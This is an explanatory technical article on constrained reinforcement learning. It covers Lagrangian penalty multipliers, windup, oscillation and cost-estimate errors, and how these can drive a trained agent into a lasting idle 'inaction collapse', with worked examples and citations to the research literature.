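# Inaction collapse in constrained training: when adaptive penalties teach an agent to do nothing

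## What is an adaptive penalty, and what does collapse into inaction mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures unwanted behaviour, and a limit on how much of it the designer will accept. An adaptive penalty is a common way to enforce that limit. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, raising the weight while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. One way this can fail is inaction collapse, in which the weight climbs until doing nothing scores better than doing the task, and the agent settles into doing nothing even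 though it could do the task within the limit.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) provides a convenient test case in which a simulated robot must reach goals without touching hazards. The robot earns reward for moving towards a goal circle and more for entering it, after which the goal moves to a new place. Hazards are circular patches on the floor that the robot can drive through, but each time step on a hazard adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit is 25 per episode, averaged over episodes, so a compliant robot can be on hazards for an average of up to 25 of an episode's 1,000 steps. The layout changes with each episode so that the agent can't memorise one safe route.

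Researchers call a problem of this kind a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a cost function with its limit d. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that policy π earns in an average episode and J_C(π) for its average total cost. The task is then to

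maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Once a robot's cost is within the limit, lowering it further earns nothing in this problem. Robots with costs of 20 and 0 both comply, so only their rewards determine which is better.

Lagrangian methods fold the two requirements into a single score, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the multiplier. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and for the multiplier that makes it as small as possible. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step downhill of size η changes λ by η(J_C − d). Since λ may not go below zero, the update becomes

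λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

*Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, gives the rule in this form. Primal-dual training alternates between the two searches, improving the policy (the primal step) and then adjusting the multiplier (the dual step). Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as a learned price of violation. λ rises while the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

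Some invented figures show what the price does. Suppose the robot has three policies to choose from, and d = 25.

| Policy | J_R | J_C | L at λ = 0 | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless driving | 25 | 60 | 25 | 7.5 | −10 |
| Careful driving | 15 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |

Reckless driving scores best when λ is below 0.25, careful driving when λ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and standing still when λ is above 0.75. In this example, 0.25 balances reward and cost. The two driving policies tie there, and a robot that drove recklessly in one episode out of eight would use up the limit exactly. A multiplier above 0.25 has overshot. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the overshoot only makes the robot more careful than it needs to be, but above 0.75 it makes the robot stop.

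### Why not set the weight by hand?

If a designer fixes λ in advance, it can be too low to deter violations. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving stays profitable under a fixed fine. With an adaptive fine, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. This is useful because people can judge a collision rate, but hardly anyone can say how many trips are worth one collision.

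Ray and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. No procedure converts a safety requirement into the correct weight before training starts. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, on eight tasks, with ten random seeds each. The best value changed with the task and the cost limit, and results at a given λ varied widely between seeds. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, point out that when designers add safety rules one at a time, each new rule may force them to retune the penalties for the old ones. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains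 robot-control models, adds that under a fixed weight a high-reward attempt can stay attractive even when it breaks the cost budget.

Adaptation may also help beyond finding the right penalty weight. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left large violations. Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.5, close to the values the adaptive method learned, did clearly better but still led to more frequent violations than the adaptive method.

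An adaptive multiplier still requires someone to choose the starting value of λ and the step size η. According to OmniSafe, a large value of either may leave the agent with a low reward. An adaptive multiplier also does not guarantee compliance. On the vision-based tasks of *HASARD* (2025), it kept costs close to the limit, but its continual adjustment caused fluctuations that prevented consistent compliance, and it often earned the lowest reward of the methods compared.

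### PPO-Lagrangian

The adaptive method in that comparison was PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag, which Ray and colleagues had used as a baseline in 2019. It joins the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that restricts how far the policy can move in one update. PPO works with advantages. The reward advantage A_R of an action estimates how much more reward it brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, and the cost advantage A_C does the same for cost. PPO-Lagrangian replaces A_R with the combination

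A_R − λA_C

inside PPO's usual objective, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) writes out. Actions with a positive combined value become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion at a time.

Bista gives an example with λ = 4 in which a drone providing network coverage can fly to a busy spot, hover, or leave for its charger. Flying to the busy spot has the largest reward advantage, 5.2, but its cost advantage of 1.4 reduces the combined value to −0.4. Hovering has a combined value of 2.0. Leaving for the charger has a reward advantage of just 0.7, but its combined value is 2.7 because it lowers expected cost. A high multiplier can thus make withdrawal rank highest even when the arithmetic is correct, although Bista's controller still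 hovers and keeps the charger as a fallback.

Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian removed an average of about 97 per cent of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO and kept 24 per cent of its return, the total reward per episode. The unconstrained agent earned part of its return by driving through hazards, so much of the loss may be unavoidable for a safe agent, and a low return is therefore weak evidence of failure.

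### When an idle agent counts as a collapse

"Inaction collapse" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for the null policy, which does nothing or as little as the setting allows. For the Goal robot, this means standing still, which earns no reward and brings no new contact with hazards. In other settings, doing nothing may cause problems. Some Safety Gym tasks contain moving objects that could hit a stationary robot, and a power plant has to meet demand.

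A training run has collapsed into inaction when its policy is close to the null policy, another policy would earn clearly more reward within the same cost limit, and further training does not bring the agent out of the idle state. The last condition matters because the multiplier λ falls while the agent is idle, which can make acting the best choice again. With the three policies in the table and η = 0.01, a reckless robot adds 0.35 to λ at every update, so three updates raise λ from 0 to 1.05, where standing still scores best. Once the robot stands still, its cost is 0 and λ drops by 0.25 per update, so careful driving scores best again after two updates. If the policy always switched to the best-scoring behavior, the idle period would end by itself, so a lasting collapse needs some further reason why the policy doesn't switch.

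Published scores can show that a policy meets part of this definition. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a four-legged robot called Doggo on the Goal task in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian ended with 5 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward and a cost of zero. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that limits cost at each policy update without a slowly learned multiplier, reached 30 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward at half the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian therefore missed a much better policy within the limit. The scores do not show whether Doggo stood still or wandered aimlessly, or whether it would have stayed stuck with more training.

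The same results suggest that the multiplier is not always the cause. PCPO, a variant of CPO that corrects each update by projecting the policy back towards the permitted set, finished that task with zero reward and zero cost, and it has no slowly learned multiplier either. Ordinary training faults can also make the return collapse. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), raising the policy's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ cut a Lagrangian agent's return on a Goal task to about zero. Another run collapsed when its cost estimate drifted to around −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100.

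### Three look-alikes

Doing nothing may be the best policy under a very strict cost limit. Spoor and colleagues trained Point, a simple simulated robot that turns and moves forwards or backwards on a flat plane, to press buttons under a cost limit of 10. The basic adaptive multiplier ended with a return of 0.47. The best fixed multiplier ended with 0.28 and still slightly exceeded the limit. At a limit of 25, an adaptive multiplier with a modified update rule stayed within the limit and reached a return of 5.41. The strict limit is the likely cause of the low returns, since even the best fixed multiplier did poorly, though a better algorithm might find a policy that all of these runs missed.

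A fixed penalty that is too high also produces an idle agent. If the designer sets λ to 1 in the three-policy example, the robot will stay still however long training lasts, because doing nothing earns the best score under that penalty. The multiplier can't overshoot because it is fixed, and the designer can solve the problem by choosing a smaller λ.

Some cautious phases are temporary. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports a multiplier that rose above 1 early in a robot's training and later settled near 0.3, as the emphasis shifted back towards reward. The constraint there was closeness to demonstrated behaviour, not a safety cost, so the case only illustrates the pattern. The power-plant study is more relevant. Its controller at first followed demand and broke the temperature limits. Its multipliers then grew, and it ended up within the limits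 while still following demand where feasible, so a run can recover from early violations. Telling these cases apart takes controlled comparisons, because the final scores can look identical.

### How much of the causal chain has evidence behind it

Inaction collapse begins when early violations push the penalty weight λ up until it overshoots. The optimiser then reduces cost at the expense of reward until the policy does nothing, and the policy stays inactive even after λ comes back down.

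The early links have the best support. According to *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), the running sum of violations usually grows fast when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that the basic update amounts to integral control, which responds to accumulated error (engineers call this build-up windup), and that cost and multiplier oscillate under it. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) lists overshoot and oscillation as the method's usual difficulties, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats oscillation as a problem.

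Corsi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking a high multiplier to poor performance. They observe that λ can climb quickly early in training and make the optimiser focus on reducing cost. In their navigation experiments, standard PPO-Lagrangian reduced violations but never reached a high success rate. However, they do not report that the robot stopped moving, and a robot can fail to reach its target in many other ways.

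There is less evidence for the remaining links. Scores like Doggo's are consistent with a policy that has become inactive, but they cover only reward and cost. Showing that the agent stays idle after the penalty has eased would require a record of both the multiplier λ and the robot's behaviour over the same period, with λ falling while the robot stands still.

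## Why does the multiplier rise too far after early violations?

The basic update keeps a running total of violations. If λ starts at zero and the floor at zero never comes into play, its value after T updates is

λ_T = η × [(J_C(π₁) − d) + (J_C(π₂) − d) + … + (J_C(π_T) − d)].

An old violation counts as much in this sum as a new one. Suppose two robots both have a cost of 25 today, exactly at the limit. One has stayed near the limit from the start, so its λ is small. The other exceeded the limit for its first hundred updates, so its λ is still large. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in constrained training generally. A long period of violation leaves a large multiplier, and if the multiplier then falls too slowly, training enforces the constraint more strictly than the designer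 asked for.

The violations usually happen early in training. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, notes that multipliers typically start at zero. The first updates therefore push the policy towards reward with almost no penalty on cost, and by the time λ is large enough to matter, the policy may have learned an unsafe way of doing the task that earns high reward.

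Control engineers use the word windup a little more narrowly. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) defines it for a controller whose output has hit a physical maximum, as when a valve is already fully open. A stronger signal can't open the valve further, so the error persists and its integral keeps growing. The multiplier is in a similar position when the policy hasn't yet learned to respond, because raising λ doesn't reduce the cost. *SPPID* (2026), a control-based method for constrained optimisation, uses the term for the opposite drift, in which the accumulated sum falls without bound while a constraint is inactive. The basic update prevents this by keeping λ at or above zero, but it sets no upper limit. Some methods add a cap, and *BCPPO* (2026) also stops adding to the sum while λ is at its cap.

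### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent chooses a single number, its activity a, between 0 (idle) and 1 (maximum). It receives a reward of 20a and incurs a cost of 100a². The cost limit is 25 and η is 0.001. The best policy within the limit is a = 0.5, which gives a cost of 25 and a reward of 10.

For a given λ, the training score is

L = 20a − λ(100a² − 25).

Its slope with respect to a is 20 − 200λa, which is zero at a = 0.1/λ. This is the best activity for a given λ, unless λ is below 0.1. The formula then gives more than 1, so the agent stays at the maximum activity, a = 1. Setting 0.1/λ to 0.5 gives λ = 0.2, the value that balances reward and cost.

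Suppose λ starts at zero and the policy stays at a = 1 for 20 updates. The cost is 100, which exceeds the allowance of 25 by 75, so λ rises by 0.075 with each update. After three updates λ is 0.225, already past the balance, and after 20 it is 1.5. The best activity is then 0.1/1.5, or about 0.07, which earns 1.3 instead of 10 and uses less than 0.5 units of the cost allowance.

If the policy then goes idle, its cost is zero and λ falls by 0.025 per update. λ has to fall by 1.3, which takes 52 updates. λ falls more slowly if the policy follows the best activity instead of idling, because the policy uses more of its allowance as λ falls. In that case, λ takes roughly 65 updates just to reach 0.21.

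At this learning rate, summing violations makes λ overshoot only when the policy lags behind the penalty. If the policy had moved to its best activity after every update, λ would have gone from 0.075 to 0.15, 0.169 and 0.179, and then risen slowly to 0.2 without passing it.

This agent's optimal activity level falls as λ grows but never reaches zero, so windup alone makes the agent nearly idle, and only temporarily.

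### Why λ rises faster than it falls

In one update λ can rise by η(J_C − d), and J_C can be as large as the task allows. It can fall by at most ηd, because cost can't go below zero and an agent can therefore be under its limit by no more than d. Dividing the rise by the fastest fall gives

(J_C − d)/d = J_C/d − 1.

At a cost of 100, λ rises three times as fast as it can fall if the limit is 25, and 19 times as fast if the limit is 5. The table repeats the worked example for three limits, with 20 updates at full activity each time.

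| Limit d | Rise per update | λ after 20 updates | Balancing λ | Fastest fall per update | Updates to return to balance at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 1.9 | 0.447 | 0.005 | about 290 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | none | 0 | never |

The learning rate η cancels out of the ratio, so a smaller η makes the penalty milder but doesn't remove the imbalance. If η is 0.0005 and the policy still takes 20 updates to react, the peak λ at a limit of 25 halves to 0.75. But λ also falls half as fast, so it needs 44 updates to return to 0.2, almost as many as with the larger η.

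At a limit of zero, λ can't fall. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) argues informally that under such extreme limits, any remaining cost raises λ, so training gives more and more weight to the constraint and ignores the task reward. It adds that these limits seldom cause oscillation, since one objective dominates. Such a run can look well behaved, with a smooth, low cost curve, even though the reward no longer influences training.

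*AutoCost* (2023) aims to meet a cost limit of zero, noting that zero expected cost means every state the agent visits is safe. In the worked example, a = 0 is the only policy that meets a zero limit, so the agent is right to do nothing. A zero limit causes problems in tasks where some careful route has no cost. After early violations, λ stays at its peak permanently, so the agent has to discover that route while being heavily penalized for every exploratory mistake.

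Some designers deliberately make penalties rise faster than they fall. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes an industrial ranking system that tightens its penalties about three times as fast as it relaxes them, because a collapse in advertising revenue does more harm than slightly lower sales. That ratio is fixed, whereas in the basic update it depends on the limit and on how badly the agent behaves. A designer who tightens the limit therefore also slows the recovery, perhaps without noticing.

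*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a quick rise and slow decline, in a multiplier that adjusts from episode to episode while an already trained agent adapts to a task. In the navigation and velocity tasks, the average multiplier peaked within three episodes and then declined slowly. In a fifth environment, DarkRoom, it peaked around the tenth. The peaks were between 25 and 46 per cent of the multiplier's cap. These averages over many tasks show the shape of the curve, but not whether λ passed its balancing value in any particular run.

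### Why λ peaks a quarter-cycle after the cost

The worked example held the policy fixed and then let it change, but in real training the policy and the multiplier change together. Platt and Barr's 1988 paper on neural networks, *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that together they behave like a weight on a spring.

They treated training as a continuous process. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the quantity to minimise (here, the negative of the reward) and g(x) the violation, J_C − d. The policy moves downhill on f + λg, and λ changes in proportion to the violation:

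ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

A dot means a rate of change over time, and α is the multiplier's learning rate, which *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* adds to the original equations. Differentiating the first equation gives

ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ − λ̇∇g,

where ∇²f and ∇²g are the matrices of second derivatives, which measure curvature. Replacing λ̇ with αg gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

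The last term acts as a spring that pulls the policy back towards the limit, g = 0, and the middle term acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles on the constraint if the state remains bounded and A is positive definite, meaning the friction opposes motion in every direction.

Friction disappears when reward and cost are both straight lines in x, because straight lines have no curvature. Take a single parameter x with reward rx and cost cx. Then ẋ = r − λc, and the violation g = cx − d changes at the rate c(r − λc). Differentiating once more gives

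g̈ = −αc²g.

This is the equation of a frictionless spring. If the violation starts at its largest value G, the solution is

g = G cos(ωt) and λ = r/c + (G√α/c) sin(ωt), with ω = c√α.

The multiplier λ oscillates around its balancing value, r/c, and peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. This delay occurs because the update rule raises λ fastest when the cost is highest and keeps raising it until the violation reaches zero. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the agent first complies. The cost then keeps falling well below the limit, and λ returns to r/c only when the cost is at its lowest.

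*Responsive Safety* found this quarter-cycle lag in a deep reinforcement learning run in which the Doggo robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200. Platt and Barr's basic equations hold the system exactly at the constraint, but in real runs a cost limit allows the agent to stay below it, and λ cannot fall below zero, which cuts off part of its oscillation.

In Platt and Barr's experiments, their method oscillated without damping when decoding noisy signals, where the objective was linear. It converged on a travelling-salesman problem with a quadratic objective. The worked example above also has some damping because its cost curve bends, and A there equals 200λ.

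Finite steps can turn steady swings into growing ones. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with gradient descent in x and ascent in y on the product xy. If both variables update simultaneously, the path spirals outwards at any positive learning rate, because each step of size η multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). Sohrabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which alternating updates kept the path bounded on problems of this type, although the swings continue.

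Published learning curves can hide all of this. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker under a limit on its height. The average over several random seeds looked stable, but a single run swung between normal walking and lying on the ground.

### A high multiplier learning rate

With η = 0.01 in the worked example, λ overshoots even if the policy responds instantly. One update at full activity takes λ from 0 to 0.75, and the best activity drops to 0.13. λ falls over the next three updates, then jumps between about 0.16 and 0.30 without settling at 0.2.

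*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the extreme case. For a fixed policy, the multiplier λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when the cost is under the limit and the maximum allowed value when the cost is over it, even with an exact cost estimate. Small steps keep λ from jumping between these two values, but it behaves almost like a switch when the steps are large.

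However, faster multiplier updates can also steady the cost. *Responsive Safety* tried a wide range of multiplier learning rates on a harder version of Doggo's Goal task, with a cost limit of 50. As the rate rose, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but returns also fell. In the button task, a rate of 0.1 made the penalty weight swing between extremes during the first 500 updates, and the paper attributes the lower returns to these fluctuations. At a rate of 0.001, the cost oscillated but returns were higher.

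The frictionless equations suggest why. A larger learning rate α shortens the cycle, whose length is 2π/(c√α). For a given swing in cost, G, it also makes the multiplier's swing, G√α/c, larger. A steady cost curve is therefore poor evidence of a steady multiplier, and a designer who tunes the learning rate on cost alone may choose a rate that lowers the reward.

Whether a learning rate is high depends on the scale of the rewards. *Responsive Safety* notes that multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the balancing λ by ten, which has the same effect on training as dividing the learning rate by ten. Shrinking the rewards has the opposite effect. If the agent in the worked example earned 2a instead of 20a, the balancing λ would be 0.02, and the same 20 violations would leave λ at 75 times the balancing value instead of 7.5 times.

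Some methods train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. This makes the effective step size harder to control. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network's gradients distort the intended step, and that adjusting the multiplier for some states also changes it for others, which amplifies the oscillations already present in primal-dual training.

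### A slow policy

Ideally, the algorithm would train the policy to convergence for each value of λ before adjusting λ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that this may take too much computation, so algorithms usually update both in parallel. Each multiplier update is then based on a policy that hasn't finished adapting to the previous penalty. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, sets the policy's learning rate far above the multiplier's for this reason.

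Platt and Barr's equation shows how large the gap has to be in the worked example. Give the policy its own learning rate ε. Near the optimum, the friction is 40ε and the stiffness of the spring is 10,000εα. A spring oscillates when the square of its friction is less than four times its stiffness, which here means

1,600ε² < 40,000εα, or ε < 25α.

When the multiplier's rate α is 0.001, the policy and multiplier oscillate if the policy's rate is below 0.025, or 25 times α. The factor of 25 is specific to this example, but the dependence on the ratio of the two rates is general, so slowing the policy can cause the same oscillation as speeding up the multiplier.

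Slowing the multiplier also has a drawback. The proofs that Lagrangian methods converge rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. *Responsive Safety* points out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect, and all of these violations count toward the total.

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) explain that the agent doesn't meet the constraint at the start of learning, so the multiplier λ grows. If the agent is slow to satisfy the constraint, λ can grow very large and destabilise learning. Their robots had to minimise control effort while maintaining a minimum level of task reward, so a large λ pushed them towards the task. A large λ favours inaction only when doing nothing is an easy way to satisfy the constraint, as it is for a robot that has to avoid hazards.

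### Errors in the cost estimate

The update needs J_C, which the algorithm must estimate from a limited number of episodes. Many methods use a critic, a learned function that predicts future totals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement of one critic for reward and another for cost.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why errors in the cost critic do more harm than errors in the reward critic. An inaccurate reward estimate can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit. If the true cost is 20, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 30, the multiplier λ goes up when it should go down.

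Overestimating the cost by a constant amount has the same effect as setting a stricter limit. In the worked example, an estimate that is always 10 too high makes the agent settle at a true cost of 15, with an activity of 0.39 instead of 0.5. λ can then fall by at most 0.015 per update instead of 0.025. If the estimate is 25 too high, λ can't fall even when the agent does nothing, just as with a limit of zero.

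In practice, Wu and colleagues found the opposite bias, an underestimate of cost. Training favours actions with a low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only because of errors in the critic. Random errors that average out to zero thus become a systematic underestimate. The problem is worse for off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from earlier policies. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic, and compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, it severely underestimated the cost and complied poorly with the limit. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* reports a similar outcome on two Goal tasks, where SAC-Lag earned good rewards but often broke the limit.

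Underestimating the cost therefore makes the multiplier too low and can't by itself explain why an agent becomes too cautious, though correcting the underestimate can. Wu and colleagues replaced the estimate with an upper bound, calculated as the average of several cost critics' estimates plus a multiple of their disagreement. This improved compliance, but the bound tends to overstate the cost, which rules out some policies that are within the limit and may reduce the reward.

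*Structural Dual Adaptation* notes that the penalty may lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late. The multiplier then keeps rising for a while after the agent has begun to comply. This delay adds to the quarter-cycle lag that the multiplier would have even with perfect information.

### Momentum on the multiplier

Many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and often speeds up ordinary training. When momentum is used to update the multiplier λ, λ can keep rising after the violations have stopped.

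Suppose each update in the worked example also adds 90 per cent of the previous step, and η is set to 0.0001 so that a constant violation eventually moves λ at the same speed as before. After 20 updates at full activity, λ is 0.91. The agent then goes idle and its cost drops to zero, but momentum keeps λ rising for 12 more updates, to a peak of about 1.19. This is lower than the basic method's peak of 1.5 because momentum takes time to build up.

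Sohrabi and colleagues give a related explanation. Compared with basic gradient ascent, positive momentum raises the multiplier more when the violation is shrinking and less when it is growing, the opposite of what a designer would want. They tested several optimisers on a small classification problem with a known best multiplier. With gradient ascent, momentum and Adam, a widely used optimiser, the multiplier oscillated and did not settle at the right value, even after tuning. It did settle with a controller that also responds to the current violation.

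The image-recognition experiment gives weaker evidence against momentum. Each layer of the network was required to keep no more than 30 per cent of its connections active. With the basic update, which has no momentum, layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, so the running total alone was enough to cause a severe overshoot, and the network lost far more capacity than necessary. With positive momentum of 0.3, the range was 2 to 26 points. Test accuracy was 84.1 per cent with the basic update and 82.5 per cent with momentum.

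### Limits that no policy can meet

If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the violation never ends and λ keeps rising. Platt and Barr give a simple example in which x must equal both 0 and 1. Their method finds a compromise between the two values, while one multiplier goes toward plus infinity and the other toward minus infinity. They suggest capping the multipliers at some large value.

The multiplier also keeps rising while the agent is still learning to meet a feasible constraint. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this with a video-game character that had to navigate to a goal. They imposed an impossible constraint, that the character never touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million training steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million.

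The ordinary multiplier grew without bound during the impossible phase. Policy updates kept getting larger, the critic's error diverged, and performance collapsed. A second version normalised the multipliers to keep them bounded, and the critic's error stayed bounded too.

This is direct evidence that a persistent violation can drive λ high enough to wreck learning, but the damage came from the size of the updates. A large λ magnifies the whole training signal as well as shifting it towards caution, and *Responsive Safety* divides its objective by 1 + λ to prevent that magnification. The critic of Roy and colleagues' agent diverged in this test, so the low return doesn't show that the character had learned to stand still.

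## Why can an agent stay idle, and where has this been seen?

If an agent stays idle after its multiplier λ has come back down, the penalty no longer explains why, so the cause must lie in how the policy learns.

### Why theory predicts recovery

The dual function D(λ) is the highest Lagrangian score that any policy achieves at a given λ. In the earlier example with three driving policies, D is 25 at λ = 0, falls to its minimum of 16.25 at λ = 0.25, and is 25 again at λ = 1. The minimum of D is never below the best reward that a compliant policy can earn, and the duality gap is the difference between them. If the robot has to pick one of the three policies, the best it can do within the limit is to drive carefully and earn 15, so the gap is 1.25. If it drives recklessly in one episode out of eight and carefully in the rest, it earns 16.25 and the gap is zero.

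*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof represents a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies gives the frequencies of another policy. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so every trade-off between those of the two policies is also achievable. If doing nothing has no cost, the null policy satisfies Slater's condition for any limit above zero.

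The dual function is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so λ has no false bottom to settle in. Paternain and colleagues bound the number of multiplier updates K that training needs:

K ≤ (λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε),

where λ₀ is the starting value, λ* the balancing value and ε the desired accuracy. A multiplier that starts much too high takes longer, but it arrives.

This result assumes that at every λ the learner finds a policy whose Lagrangian score is within δ of the best. An idle policy can make δ large. In the three-policy example, standing still scores 0 at λ = 0 and reckless driving scores 25, so δ must be at least 25. The theorem then guarantees only that D(λ) ends up within about 25 of 16.25, which is already true for every λ between 0 and 1.65.

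Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect learning on a small grid. The agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they used an exact path search to find the best policy for each λ, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update. Both agents learned to cross the safe bridge, so approximate learning was good enough for a task of this size.

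Other proofs rely on parts of the algorithm learning at different speeds. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) treats λ as fixed when analysing the policy, and treats the policy as fully adapted when analysing λ. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the critic learn fastest and the multiplier slowest, and proves convergence to a locally optimal policy, though it notes that the conditions may be strict and ideal.

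A locally optimal policy may be idle. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) prove in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that their algorithm, RCPO, converges to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the penalty signal also satisfies it. Their example is a robot with a limit on average torque, the turning force of its motors. A policy that applies no torque satisfies this limit and is a local minimum of the cost. The guarantee holds if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point, so a robot that ended up motionless would be consistent with the theorem.

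Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for drones in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. Under their assumptions, λ stays bounded and the policy keeps returning to within any small margin of the limit, but the theorem does not cover how well the drone does its task.

The gap can also be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities only within a range, and zero when the designer knows them exactly.

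### A flat region around inaction

In the earlier worked example, the agent always had an incentive to move because even the smallest activity earned some reward. Suppose instead that activity below 0.2 earns nothing, as with a robot that gets nowhere until it coordinates its legs. Above 0.2, the reward is 20(a − 0.2). The cost is still 100a² and the limit is still 25.

A multiplier λ of 0.2 still balances reward and cost, and at that value an activity of 0.5 scores 1 point more than idling. But at an activity of 0.1 the slope of the score is −4, so a gradient step makes the agent less active. When λ reaches zero, the score is flat between activities of 0 and 0.2, so gradient steps there no longer reduce activity but don't increase it either. The agent can discover that acting scores higher than idling only if random exploration carries it past an activity of 0.2.

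The multiplier λ cannot fall below zero, which also creates an imbalance. In the three-policy example, careful driving beats standing still by 15 − 20λ, so its advantage is at most 15, while its disadvantage grows without limit as λ rises. At λ = 3 the disadvantage is 45, so a few updates during a spike in λ can push the policy towards inaction harder than any later update can push it back.

### Weak learning signals

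*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* divides the training objective by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, the reward has 10 per cent of its original weight.

This division shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it does not change which policy scores best. It matters when the agent is already idle and the cost can't go any lower, because the cost then contributes little or no gradient and the reward gradient is a tenth of its normal size. The effect fades as λ falls, and the reward is back at half weight when λ = 1. Optimisers such as Adam also cancel much of the effect, because they scale each step by the recent size of the gradient. The rescaling can slow an agent's recovery, but it is unlikely to prevent it.

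A policy that almost never acts has a more stubborn problem. Suppose it acts with probability p and otherwise stands still, and a single parameter θ sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If acting scores Δ more than standing still, the slope of the expected score with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)Δ.

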